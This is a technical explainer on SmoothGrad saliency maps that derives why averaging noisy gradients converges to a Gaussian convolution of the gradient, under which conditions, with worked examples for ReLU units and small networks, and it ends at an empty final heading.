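# SmoothGrad as a Monte Carlo estimate of a Gaussian convolution of the gradient

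## Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and the mathematics it uses

SmoothGrad shows which parts of an input a neural network's output is most sensitive to. It adds random noise to each of many copies of the input, computes the gradient of the output at every noisy copy and averages those gradients. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed it to reduce the speckle in plots of an image classifier's plain gradient. It is still widely used. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, call techniques of this kind "now standard on images", though they argue against them for weather maps.

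SmoothGrad averages the gradient over randomly chosen points around the input. As the number of points grows, this average converges to the convolution of the gradient with a Gaussian, which is a weighted average of the gradient over all inputs around the original one, with weights that depend on the variance of the noise. The number of points and the variance are separate choices, and a poor choice of each causes a different problem.

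### Scores, gradients and saliency maps

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The network computes one score per class (a logit) from these numbers and predicts the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, can turn the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

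An explanation deals with one of these outputs at a time. The score function f is that output as a function of the d input values, for instance the score for "gazelle". Papers differ on which output to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit, while *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) uses the probability. The choice affects both the size of the gradient and which classes it depends on. With only two classes, the gradient of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the gradients of the two logits, so it depends on both classes. At p = 0.99, it is only about a hundredth of that difference. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used the raw score to generate images that maximise a class, because an optimiser can raise a probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

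The gradient of f at an input x is the list of its d partial derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that one input value changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, interpreted the sign of an entry as the direction of the effect and its absolute value as the amount of influence. They also treated explanations as a vector field, with an arrow attached to every possible input. SmoothGrad uses the gradient field G, which assigns to every input x the gradient of f at x. The plain gradient for one photograph is a single value of G, while SmoothGrad also uses the values of G at nearby inputs.

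A saliency map shows one such value, or a smoothed version of it. Simonyan and colleagues motivated theirs with a linear score, f(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but its gradient at a given image provides the best linear approximation near that image, so they used the gradient in place of w. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. For colour images they kept the largest absolute value among the three channels, so a pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets 0.5. For greyscale maps, PAIR's *Saliency Library*, code from a Google research group, sums the absolute values instead, which gives 0.8 for the same pixel.

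Smilkov and colleagues found that maps of ImageNet photographs were clearer when they used the absolute value of the gradient, because the sign can depend on the background. For example, the gradient for a ball can be negative if the ball is dark on a bright background and positive if it is white on a dark one. They thought the sign was worth keeping for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are always white. They also capped pixel values at the 99th percentile, since a few outliers can otherwise make the rest of the map almost black.

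### Why the raw maps look noisy

Even with the cap, a plain gradient map tends to have bright specks in places that mean nothing to a human viewer. Smilkov and colleagues (who say "sensitivity map" for saliency map) allowed that these scattered pixels might be central to how the network decides. They preferred the explanation that the partial derivatives of f fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, so the value at any one point means little. They noted that ordinary training gives no reason to expect smooth derivatives. Most image networks also use the ReLU, an activation function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so the gradient of a network built from ReLUs can jump too.

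Their evidence is a plot for a single pixel. They took an image x, drew one noise image v from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.01, and moved along the short line segment x + tv as t went from 0 to 1, recording the partial derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values. They divided each derivative by the largest entry of the gradient at the same point, so that a fluctuation too small to matter in the map would also look small in the plot. The derivatives changed a great deal, even though the images at the two ends look identical to a person and the network classified every image in between correctly.

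This is good evidence that the gradient fluctuates sharply, though it comes from one pixel, one image and one direction. It is weaker evidence that the fluctuation is meaningless, and the SmoothGrad paper calls its own explanation a conjecture. The paper leaves open the possibility that SmoothGrad sharpens maps for another reason, such as noise acting differently on different textures.

### The algorithm

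If the gradient at one point is unreliable, an average over the neighbourhood may do better. Smilkov and colleagues wanted to smooth the gradient with a Gaussian kernel, but the exact calculation is hopeless in so many dimensions. Even a crude grid with ten values per input would take 10^150,528 gradients for the image above. So they sampled:

1. Choose a number of samples n and a standard deviation σ.
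2. Draw n noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_n. Every entry of every vector is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. Add each noise vector to the original input x.
4. Compute the gradient of the same score f at each of the n noisy inputs.
5. Average the n gradients entry by entry.

In symbols,

Ĝ_n(x) = (1/n) · [G(x + ε₁) + … + G(x + ε_n)].

SmoothGrad leaves the network unchanged and requires n backward passes instead of one. It averages the signed gradients, and any absolute value is taken afterwards, when drawing the map. Sarpong and Commey instead average the absolute values of the gradients, which defines a different quantity. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) keeps every noisy image within the valid range from 0 to 1, so the noise is no longer exactly Gaussian.

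| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| f | Score function | The single output under explanation, as a function of d input values |
| G | Gradient field | Assigns to every input the gradient of f there |
| n | Number of samples | How many noisy copies enter the average |
| σ and σ² | Standard deviation and variance | Size of the noise in each input value |
| α | Noise level | σ divided by the range of valid input values |
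| p_σ | Noise density | Density of Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each input value, independently |
| Ĝ_n | SmoothGrad estimate | The average of n gradients |
| G_σ | Smoothed gradient | The limit of Ĝ_n as n grows |
| f_σ | Smoothed function | The convolution of f with p_σ |
| Ĝ_n − G_σ | Sampling error | What a finite n leaves over |

Some papers describe σ inconsistently. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it "the variance", although the paper's covariance matrix has σ² on the diagonal. Bansal and colleagues call it the standard deviation but write the noise as N(0, σ), where the second argument is usually the variance. On inputs from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.15 is a variance of 0.0225. A reader who took 0.15 for the variance would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.39, more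 than two and a half times the intended value.

The effect of a given standard deviation σ also depends on the input's units, which is why the noise level α is useful. Zhou and colleagues work with ImageNet images whose values run from −2.12 to 2.64 after normalisation, so α = 0.2 means σ = 0.95. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, defaults to a standard deviation of 1.0 in the input's units, which is a noise level of 21% on those normalised images and 100% on images scaled from 0 to 1.

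### The original advice on σ and n

Smilkov and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on a small MNIST network. To choose the noise level σ, they drew maps for five photographs of gazelles at several noise levels, using 50 noisy copies for each map. Noise of 10 to 20% of the input range seemed to them to balance the sharpness of the map against the structure of the original image, though they added that the ideal level depends on the input. To choose the number of samples n, they held the noise at 10% and increased n. The maps became smoother, but they saw little further change beyond 50 samples.

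These were judgements by eye, as the SmoothGrad paper acknowledges. There was no ground truth to compare a map with, and the paper calls the quantitative evaluation of maps an unsolved problem. It also reports that, in a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, with the largest effect on objects against a uniform background. A map counted as coherent if it highlighted the object and little else, so even a perfectly accurate map would fail this test if the network used the background.

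Researchers still use the noise level and sample count recommended in 2017. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, chose noise of 5 to 20% and about 50 samples, based partly on their own grid of maps and partly on the 2017 advice. They smooth the gradient of a measure of how much a training image influenced a prediction, rather than the gradient of a class score. Software defaults are lower, at 25 samples in PAIR's library and 5 in Captum.

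Other visual assessments have not always agreed. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) reports experiments on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset in which no value of σ seemed to give a sharp map for either of two networks, even with 100 samples. Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of n by comparing maps made from 50 samples with maps made from 100, 200, 500 and 800, and found that maps that look stable can still differ pixel by pixel. In one example, the difference between the 50-sample and 800-sample maps was more than five times as large for an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier as for a version trained to withstand adversarial changes to its input. Viewers therefore stop noticing improvement at roughly 50 samples, although the average continues to change, more and more slowly, as further independent samples are added.

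### Expectation, Monte Carlo estimation and convolution

To say what the average is moving towards takes a little probability. The expectation of a random quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. For a fair die it is 3.5. With continuous noise an integral replaces the sum and a density replaces the probabilities, so the expected gradient at a noisy copy of x is

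E[G(x + ε)] = ∫ G(x + u) p_σ(u) du,

where u runs over every possible noise vector and small vectors get more weight than large ones.

Monte Carlo estimation replaces an integral like this with an average over random draws. Someone who averages fifty rolls of a die will probably get a result near 3.5, without listing the faces and their probabilities. SmoothGrad does the same with gradients. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, give the finite average and the expectation separate symbols. This is helpful because the name "SmoothGrad" covers both. Essafouri and colleagues define it as the finite average, while Sarpong and Commey define it as an expectation.

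Convolution slides a weighting function k, the kernel, along another function g and combines the values of g around each position:

(g ∗ k)(x) = ∫ g(x − u) k(u) du.

If the weights are positive and sum to one, the result is a weighted average. The minus sign makes no difference when the kernel is symmetric, like the Gaussian density, because u and −u then have the same weight.

As a small example, let g be a step function on the integers, equal to 0 at negative positions and 1 from zero onwards, much like the slope of a ReLU. Let the kernel have weights 1/4 at −1, 1/2 at 0 and 1/4 at 1, so that the convolution is a sum instead of an integral. At x = −1, the kernel covers g(−2) = 0, g(−1) = 0 and g(0) = 1, so the weighted average is 1/4. At x = 0, it covers the values 0, 1 and 1, so the average is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The last row of the table repeats the calculation with the outer weights moved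 to −2 and 2.

| Position x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step g(x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow kernel | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide kernel | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

Smoothing has turned the sudden jump into a gradual climb. We could also estimate these numbers by Monte Carlo. At x = 0, we would draw many offsets of −1, 0 or 1 with the kernel's weights as probabilities, and average the values of g at the shifted positions. With four draws the result is exactly 3/4 only 42% of the time, and more draws bring it closer on average. But at x = 1 the narrow kernel gives 1 and the wide one gives 3/4, so more draws from the wide kernel bring the average closer to 3/4, not to 1. Likewise, raising n in SmoothGrad brings the estimate closer to the Gaussian convolution of the gradient, while changing σ changes which convolution is being estimated.

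In the example, g is a fixed function with a jump in it, and the average blends its values on the two sides. A trained network's gradient is normally fixed too, so computing it twice at the same x gives the same result. The "noise" in a raw map is variation from one input to the next, and blending reduces it whether or not it is meaningful. This differs from a common explanation of why SmoothGrad works, given in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that the added noise and the gradient noise cancel out while the main signal remains.

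Zhou and colleagues derive the limit of Ĝ_n(x), as n goes to infinity, as (G ∗ p_σ)(x), the gradient field convolved with the noise density. Their short derivation doesn't state the conditions on f, which deserve a closer look when f is a ReLU network because it has many kinks.

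## Why the average converges to a convolution

The limit (G ∗ p_σ)(x) takes only a few lines to derive. The conditions on the network and the noise need more care.

### From the sample average to the convolution

All n noise vectors have the same distribution, so every term G(x + ε_i) has the same expectation. Expectations add, and therefore

E[Ĝ_n(x)] = (1/n) · n · E[G(x + ε)] = E[G(x + ε)].

This is true for every n, even n = 1. A single noisy gradient is already correct on average, and further samples only reduce the scatter. The expectation is the integral ∫ G(x + u) p_σ(u) du, which has x + u where a convolution has x − u. Substituting u = −v gives

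∫ G(x − v) p_σ(−v) dv,

which is the convolution of G with the reflected noise density. The Gaussian is symmetric, so the reflection changes nothing, and the expectation equals (G ∗ p_σ)(x), the smoothed gradient G_σ(x).

If the noise is asymmetric, the convolution kernel is the reflection of the noise distribution and differs from the distribution itself. Take the step function g on the integers again, 0 at negative positions and 1 from zero onwards, and let the noise be 0 or 1 with equal probability. At x = −1, the average over noisy copies tends to (g(−1) + g(0))/2 = 1/2. Convolving g with the noise's own weights gives (g(−1) + g(−2))/2 = 0, while the reflected weights, half on 0 and half on −1, give the correct value of 1/2. So a version of SmoothGrad whose noise could only brighten pixels would converge to a convolution with the mirror image of the noise distribution. Subtracting the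 noise instead of adding it would remove the reflection.

### What the law of large numbers requires

By the strong law of large numbers, the average Ĝ_n(x) converges to G_σ(x) with probability one if the draws are independent and come from one distribution, and if E‖G(x + ε)‖, the expected length of the noisy gradient, is finite. Without such conditions, a correct expectation does not guarantee that the average converges.

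ReLU networks meet the condition at every σ. A finite network has finitely many on-off patterns of its units, and the score is linear in the input within each pattern. The gradient therefore takes only finitely many values, so its length is bounded. Where two linear pieces meet, the gradient may not exist, and software fills in a value by convention. This convention doesn't affect the limit, because these places have zero volume and an input with Gaussian noise added lands on them with probability zero.

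The condition can fail for functions that grow very fast, although no ordinary classifier grows this way. Let f(x) = exp(x²) with a single input, so that the gradient is 2x·exp(x²). The Gaussian density falls off like exp(−u²/(2σ²)), which outpaces this growth only if σ² < 1/2. Otherwise the expectation does not exist, and rare, enormous gradients keep the average from settling however many samples it contains. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme case, four nested exponentials of x², whose average is infinite under virtually any noise that can reach every point.

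### Who derived it, and how

When Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad in 2017, they already treated sampling as a substitute for Gaussian smoothing, but they did not state a limit or its conditions. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) expressed SmoothGrad's expectation as the gradient of f convolved with a Gaussian. Two 2024 papers that share some authors used convolution to explain why the method works.

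In the paper on AdaptGrad, a variant of SmoothGrad that adapts the noise to each input value, Zhou and colleagues rewrite each term G(x + ε) as G(x + ε)p(ε)/p(ε), where p is the density of the noise, and then appeal to Monte Carlo integration. They credit the view of SmoothGrad as a Monte Carlo method to the earlier paper on NoiseGrad, which perturbs a network's weights instead of its input.

Importance sampling multiplies and divides by a density to compute an average under one distribution using draws from another. Suppose the kernel has weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on the offsets −1, 0 and 1, but each offset is drawn with probability 1/3. Multiplying each value by the ratio of its kernel weight to its sampling probability (3/4, 3/2 and 3/4) corrects for the difference. For the step function at x = 0, the values are 0, 1 and 1, and the corrected average is (0 + 3/2 + 3/4)/3 = 3/4, as before.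 In SmoothGrad the draws already come from the distribution that defines the average, so every ratio is 1. Multiplying and dividing by the density is therefore correct but unnecessary, because the definition of an expectation gives the same integral directly.

In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) start from mollification, a standard way to smooth a rough function by convolving it with a narrow kernel φ. They draw offsets t from any density p and average G(x − t)φ(t)/p(t). As long as p is positive wherever φ is, the kernel determines the limit and p affects only how fast the average approaches it. Setting φ and p to the same Gaussian gives SmoothGrad. Their proof of convergence shows that the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This requires each term to have finite variance, which is a stronger condition than the strong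 law of large numbers needs, and they do not list it as an assumption.

Their definition of a mollifier also has a flaw. It requires compact support, meaning that the kernel is zero outside some bounded region, but they state that a Gaussian satisfies it, even though a Gaussian is positive everywhere. A later condition requires kernels to be positive everywhere, which contradicts compact support. Of the five kernels they try, only the rectangular one has compact support, and it violates the later condition.

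The flaw is harmless for ordinary networks. The proof that the estimate has the right expectation doesn't use compact support. Compact support removes the need for growth conditions. A compactly supported kernel can smooth even exp(x²), because it gives zero weight to distant values. A Gaussian gives them some weight, so the fix is to drop compact support and require instead that the expectation exist, which it does for ReLU networks.

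The framework allows many kernels besides the Gaussian, and the experiments give little reason to prefer any of them. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the five strongest pixels of each map fell inside the box around the object. Averaged over three ImageNet classifiers, the hit rate was 0.704 with the Gaussian, 0.693 with the rectangular kernel and 0.675 with what they call the Poisson kernel (the Cauchy density, which has very heavy tails). But the Poisson kernel did slightly better than the Gaussian on two of the three networks, and its average was lower only because it scored 0.552 against 0.664 on MobileNet. Two of the five kernels, "hyperbolic" and "sigmoid", are the same curve at different widths, so any gap between their scores must come from the chosen width or from random sampling.

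### The gradient of a smoothed function

SmoothGrad averages gradients. It would be just as natural to average the score itself over noisy inputs, which gives the smoothed function

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] = (f ∗ p_σ)(x),

and then to take the gradient of that. If the two procedures agree, a SmoothGrad map with enough samples is the ordinary gradient map of a definite function, namely the score after Gaussian smoothing.

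The Gaussian convolution of the gradient G equals the gradient of the Gaussian-smoothed f when f is locally Lipschitz and G does not grow too fast. Locally Lipschitz means that within any bounded region, the change in f between two points is at most some constant times the distance between them, so f can have kinks but not jumps. For the growth condition, it is enough that ‖G(y)‖ ≤ A(1 + ‖y‖^m) for some constants A and m, wherever G exists.

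To prove it, shift input number i by a small amount h, writing e_i for the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The rate of change of the smoothed function is

[f_σ(x + h·e_i) − f_σ(x)]/h = ∫ {[f(x + u + h·e_i) − f(x + u)]/h} p_σ(u) du.

As h shrinks, the quotient in braces tends to the partial derivative of f at x + u, provided that f has one there. Rademacher's theorem guarantees this for a locally Lipschitz function everywhere except on a set of zero volume, which contributes nothing to the integral. It remains to show that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. For shifts no larger than 1, the quotient cannot exceed the steepest slope of f within distance 1 of x + u, which is at most A(1 + (‖x + u‖ + 1)^m). That bound does not depend on h, and its Gaussian average is finite because all powers of a Gaussian variable have finite expectations. The dominated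 convergence theorem then allows the limit to move inside the integral, and

∇f_σ(x) = ∫ G(x + u) p_σ(u) du = G_σ(x).

A ReLU network satisfies the condition with m = 0. Linear layers and ReLUs are Lipschitz, and so is any finite composition of them, which bounds the gradient's norm. Max pooling and a softmax applied to the logits are also Lipschitz, so adding them doesn't change this.

Several published statements of this result use conditions that do not quite fit. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026), which uses noise to smooth a planning problem, assumes a continuously differentiable function. This excludes ReLU networks, even though the conclusion holds for them. The *Axiomatization* paper moves the limit inside the integral without giving any condition, but its Cauchy kernel shows that some condition is necessary. For a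 single ReLU under Cauchy noise, the smoothed gradient is finite at every x, but the smoothed function is infinite because the heavy tails reach far into the region where the ReLU is large.

### Where the exchange fails

Now let f be a step function of one input, equal to 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. A noisy input has zero probability of landing exactly on the jump, so SmoothGrad returns 0 for every n and σ. But the smoothed function is the probability that x + ε is at least zero, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 with slope p_σ(x). With σ = 0.15, its slope at the jump is 1/(0.15·√(2π)), or about 2.66.

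The proof fails because no integrable bound on the quotient holds for all h at once. For a small positive h, the quotient is 1/h on an interval of width h and zero elsewhere. As h shrinks, the interval narrows to a point but the quotient on it grows in proportion, so the integral stays close to p_σ(x) even though the quotient tends to zero almost everywhere. Scores like this in practice include a decision tree's output and any score computed after rounding the pixels, which are both made of steps.

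The step function is therefore a useful test for stated conditions. Sarpong and Commey describe the signed average as the exact gradient of a smoothed model, and they require f to be locally integrable with a gradient of at most polynomial growth. A step function meets these conditions if "gradient" has its ordinary meaning, since its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Their statement is right only for the weak gradient, which is defined through integration by parts. The weak gradient of a step function is an infinitely narrow spike at the jump, which is not a function with polynomial growth. The proposition in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* requires only that f be bounded, which a step function also satisfies, but its proof relies on a lemma for locally Lipschitz functions, which excludes step functions.

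Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. It discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, so its map need not be the gradient of any function. Smilkov and colleagues applied their noise averaging to this method as well and found the maps more coherent. The average still converges to a convolution, since the derivation above works for any integrable vector field, but the smoothed map need not be a gradient either.

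A network with two inputs is enough to show this. Let

f(x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y)),

which equals x − y when x > y > 0, and 0 when y > x > 0. Where x > y > 0, the true gradient is (1, −1). Guided backpropagation discards the negative value at the ReLU for y and returns (1, 0). Where y > x > 0, both return (0, 0). If some function had the guided arrows as its gradient, the second entry, always 0, would mean that the function did not depend on y. Then its slope in x could not depend on y either, yet the first entry switches from 1 to 0 as y passes x.

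Smoothing does not turn this network's guided map into the gradient of a smoothed score, whatever the value of σ. For inputs many standard deviations above zero, the second entry stays practically 0, while the first becomes the probability that x + ε₁ exceeds y + ε₂, which still falls as y rises.

### Stein's identity

In the integral for f_σ, the input x can sit in either of two places. Writing y for the noisy input x + u moves x out of f and into the density:

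f_σ(x) = ∫ f(y) p_σ(y − x) dy.

The Gaussian is smooth, so differentiating with respect to x now requires nothing of f except moderate growth. The gradient of p_σ(y − x) with respect to x is (y − x)/σ² times p_σ(y − x), and y − x is just the noise ε. Hence

∇f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)ε]/σ².

*Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* (2023) justifies this exchange too by dominated convergence, with a slightly wider Gaussian providing the bound. When f also meets the conditions of the previous theorem, the left side equals the smoothed gradient, and the result is Stein's identity:

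G_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)ε]/σ².

A linear score f(x) = w·x + b, whose gradient is w, gives a quick check of the formula E[f(x + ε)ε]/σ². The constant part w·x + b multiplies ε, whose expectation is zero, so it drops out. This leaves E[(w·ε)ε]/σ² = σ²w/σ² = w. Petersen and colleagues mistakenly print the factor for noise with variance σ² as ε/σ instead of ε/σ². Their version would give σw, which at σ = 0.15 is less than a sixth of the correct gradient. Their formula for standard Gaussian noise multiplied by a scale is correct.

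The right-hand side of the identity needs only the scores of noisy inputs, not gradients, so someone who can query a model but cannot see inside it could still estimate the map that SmoothGrad converges to. That map is also the slope of the linear function of ε that best fits f(x + ε) by least squares. The smoothed gradient therefore describes the best linear approximation to the score over the noisy inputs, while the plain gradient describes the best one at x.

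Estimates from scores are noisier, though. For the linear score, one SmoothGrad sample equals w exactly, while one sample of f(x + ε)ε/σ² depends on the random ε and even on b, which doesn't affect the slope. Petersen and colleagues recommend first subtracting a constant such as f(x) from every score, which leaves the expectation unchanged and removes much of the noise.

For the step function, the score-based formula gives p_σ(x), the true slope of the smoothed function, while averaging gradients gives 0. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends the score-based estimator when f is not absolutely continuous, such as when it has a jump. (The book calls this the score function estimator, where "score" means the gradient of a log density, not a class score.) It also notes that the estimator is unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed function but biased for that of the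 original function. SmoothGrad is biased in the same way wherever the smoothed and plain gradients differ.

Second derivatives of a ReLU network run into the step function's problem. The gradient of such a network is itself made of steps, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and averaging them over noisy inputs gives zero. *SmoothHess* (2023) avoids this by letting the Gaussian take the derivative. Applying the same argument to each entry of G gives

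∂²f_σ/∂x_i∂x_j = E[G_i(x + ε)ε_j]/σ²,

which measures how strongly inputs i and j interact in the smoothed score. The gradients in this formula are those that SmoothGrad already computes, now multiplied by their noise vectors before averaging. *SmoothHess* notes that the usual lemma behind the formula fails for ReLU networks, because it describes second derivatives of the network itself. What the formula does give is the second derivatives of the smoothed function, which exist to every order.

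### Nearby images and neighbouring pixels

In (G ∗ p_σ)(x), x and u are whole images, so the convolution averages the gradient over slightly different versions of the photograph. Each pixel's derivative is averaged only with the same pixel's derivative in the other versions. "Gaussian smoothing" of a saliency map could also mean blurring the finished map, as photo software would, but that mixes the derivatives of neighbouring pixels within a single photograph.

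SmoothGrad's average converges to the gradient of a Gaussian-smoothed score, which can differ sharply from a spatial blur of the gradient map. Suppose the score is linear, with weights that alternate between 1 and −1 from one pixel to the next. The gradient is the same at every input, so SmoothGrad returns the alternating pattern unchanged at any σ. A spatial blur with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 reduces the pattern to 0 at every pixel, since 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 where the weight is 1 and the signs are reversed where it is −1. Now suppose the score is a rapidly oscillating function of the total brightness. All pixels then have the same derivative, so a blur leaves the map unchanged, while SmoothGrad averages the oscillations towards zero.

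Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, compared spatial blurring with SmoothGrad on older image networks. They arranged confidently classified photographs of four different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured the share of each map's positive values that fell in the quarter showing the class being explained. A uniform map would score 0.25. They made the maps with Input × Gradient, which multiplies each derivative by its pixel value, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the input. They blurred one version of each map with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels on a grid 448 pixels across. For the other version, they used SmoothGrad with 15 samples and whichever noise level between 1 and 30% scored best.

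The spatial blur located the right quarter much better and required no extra passes through the network, but it did not improve Input × Gradient on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation layers, which re-centre the signals inside the network and so scramble the signs of the pixels' contributions. In a second test, they cut the connections so that the other three quarters could not affect the score. The blur did slightly worse there because it leaked values across the borders.

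This test favours blurring because it counts only positive values and checks only whether they fall in the correct quarter. Blurring over a wide neighbourhood lets scattered positive and negative values cancel, which improves the score even if all fine detail disappears. SmoothGrad's deficit may also be partly sampling error, since 15 samples is well short of the 50 that Smilkov and colleagues suggested.

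## Smoothed gradients that can be computed exactly

For a few simple functions, the convolution G ∗ p_σ has a formula, which shows the effect of σ without any sampling error.

### A wavy function

Let f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(60x), where x is a single input. The sine term changes the score by at most 0.05, but it dominates the slope, G(x) = 1 + 3 cos(60x). The slope is 4 at x = 0 and −2 at x = π/60, about 0.05 away. This is an idealised version of the rapid fluctuation that Smilkov and colleagues suspected of causing speckled maps.

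Smoothing G requires the average of cos(60x + 60ε), which equals cos(60x)cos(60ε) − sin(60x)sin(60ε). The second term averages to zero because the sine is odd and the noise is symmetric. For the first, write m(k) = E[cos(kε)]. Its derivative with respect to k is −E[ε sin(kε)], which Stein's identity turns into −σ²k·m(k). The solution with m(0) = 1 is m(k) = exp(−k²σ²/2), and k = 60 gives

G_σ(x) = 1 + 3 exp(−1800σ²) cos(60x).

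| σ | 0 (plain gradient) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G_σ at x = 0 | 4 | 3.51 | 2.46 | 1.03 |
| G_σ at x = π/60 | −2 | −1.51 | −0.46 | 0.97 |

Smoothing leaves the trend's slope at 1 for every σ and shrinks the wave by a factor that depends on its frequency. Once σ exceeds about 0.025, the smoothed slope is positive everywhere. These results hold in the limit as the number of samples grows. Estimates from a finite sample would scatter around them, since individual gradients range from −2 to 4.

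At x = 0, the plain gradient of 4 and the smoothed gradient of 1.03 approximate the average slope of f over steps of different sizes. Moving from 0 to 0.01 raises f by 0.038, an average slope of 3.8, which is close to the plain gradient. Moving from 0 to 0.1 raises f by 0.086, an average slope of 0.86, which is much closer to the smoothed gradient.

### One ReLU unit

Let f(x) = ReLU(z), where z = w·x + b is the pre-activation of a single unit with weights w and bias b. The gradient is w when z is positive and 0 when it is negative.

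Noise changes the pre-activation to z + w·ε. The term w·ε is a sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian too, with standard deviation σ‖w‖. A noisy gradient is therefore w with the probability that z + w·ε is positive, and 0 otherwise. On average this gives

G_σ(x) = w Φ(z/(σ‖w‖)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The table shows the factor Φ for a unit with ‖w‖ = 1.

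| σ | 0 (plain gradient) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0.1 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.691 | 0.540 |
| z = −0.1 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.309 | 0.460 |

A unit that is off at x contributes to the smoothed map but not to the plain one. For a single unit, σ changes the length of the smoothed gradient but not its direction.

The ratio |z|/‖w‖ is the distance from x to the boundary where the unit switches, so the factor depends on that distance in units of σ. The length of the noise vector is a poor guide to whether the unit will switch. With 150,528 inputs and σ = 0.15, a typical noise vector has length σ√d, or about 58, but its component along any one fixed direction has a standard deviation of only 0.15. A unit whose boundary is 0.5 away will therefore almost always keep its state.

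The smoothed score has a formula too. For standard normal noise, *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) derives the average of ReLU(z + ε) as zΦ(z) + φ(z), where φ is the standard normal density. Its derivative is Φ(z) + zφ(z) − zφ(z) = Φ(z), as expected. (The same proof opens with a slightly different formula, which would be right for noise with variance 1/2.)

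Mobahi (2016), in *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion*, gives exact Gaussian-smoothed forms for the ReLU and the sign function but notes that tanh has none. Mobahi approximates the smoothed tanh by tanh(x/√(1 + πσ²/2)). At σ = 1, the approximation has slope 0.624 at zero, while the true smoothed tanh has slope of about 0.606.

### One hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer adds up many such units:

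f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_pReLU(w_p·x + b_p) + c.

Expectations add, even when the same noise drives all the units, so

G_σ(x) = Σ_j a_j w_j Φ(z_j/(σ‖w_j‖)).

*Network Moments* (Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact mean score of such a network under Gaussian input noise, and differentiating that formula produces these Φ factors. The formula for the mean uses only each unit's pre-activation and noise level, but the paper's formula for the variance of the score also uses the correlation between every pair of units.

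With several units, σ can change the direction of the map as well as its length. For example, a network with two inputs can have two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with a = 1. The pre-activations are 0.1 and −0.1 at image A, and −0.1 and 0.1 at image B.

| σ | Map at A | Map at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 0.05 | (0.977, 0.023) | (0.023, 0.977) |
| 0.2 | (0.691, 0.309) | (0.309, 0.691) |
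| 1 | (0.540, 0.460) | (0.460, 0.540) |

The maps at σ = 1 are nearly the same, even though the plain maps have nothing in common. As σ grows, every ratio z_j/(σ‖w_j‖) shrinks to zero and every factor tends to Φ(0) = 1/2, so the smoothed gradient tends to ½ Σ_j a_j w_j, which does not depend on x. For large σ, each factor differs from 1/2 by roughly 0.4·z_j/(σ‖w_j‖), so the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/σ.

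The limit is one half because ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) uses this identity to split any network of this kind into a linear part and a sum of absolute values. The linear part has gradient ½ Σ_j a_j w_j everywhere, so smoothing does not change it. All the differences between images' maps come from the absolute values. Each absolute value has slope 1 on one side and −1 on the other, so wide noise averages its slope to zero.

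### Logistic noise and the softplus

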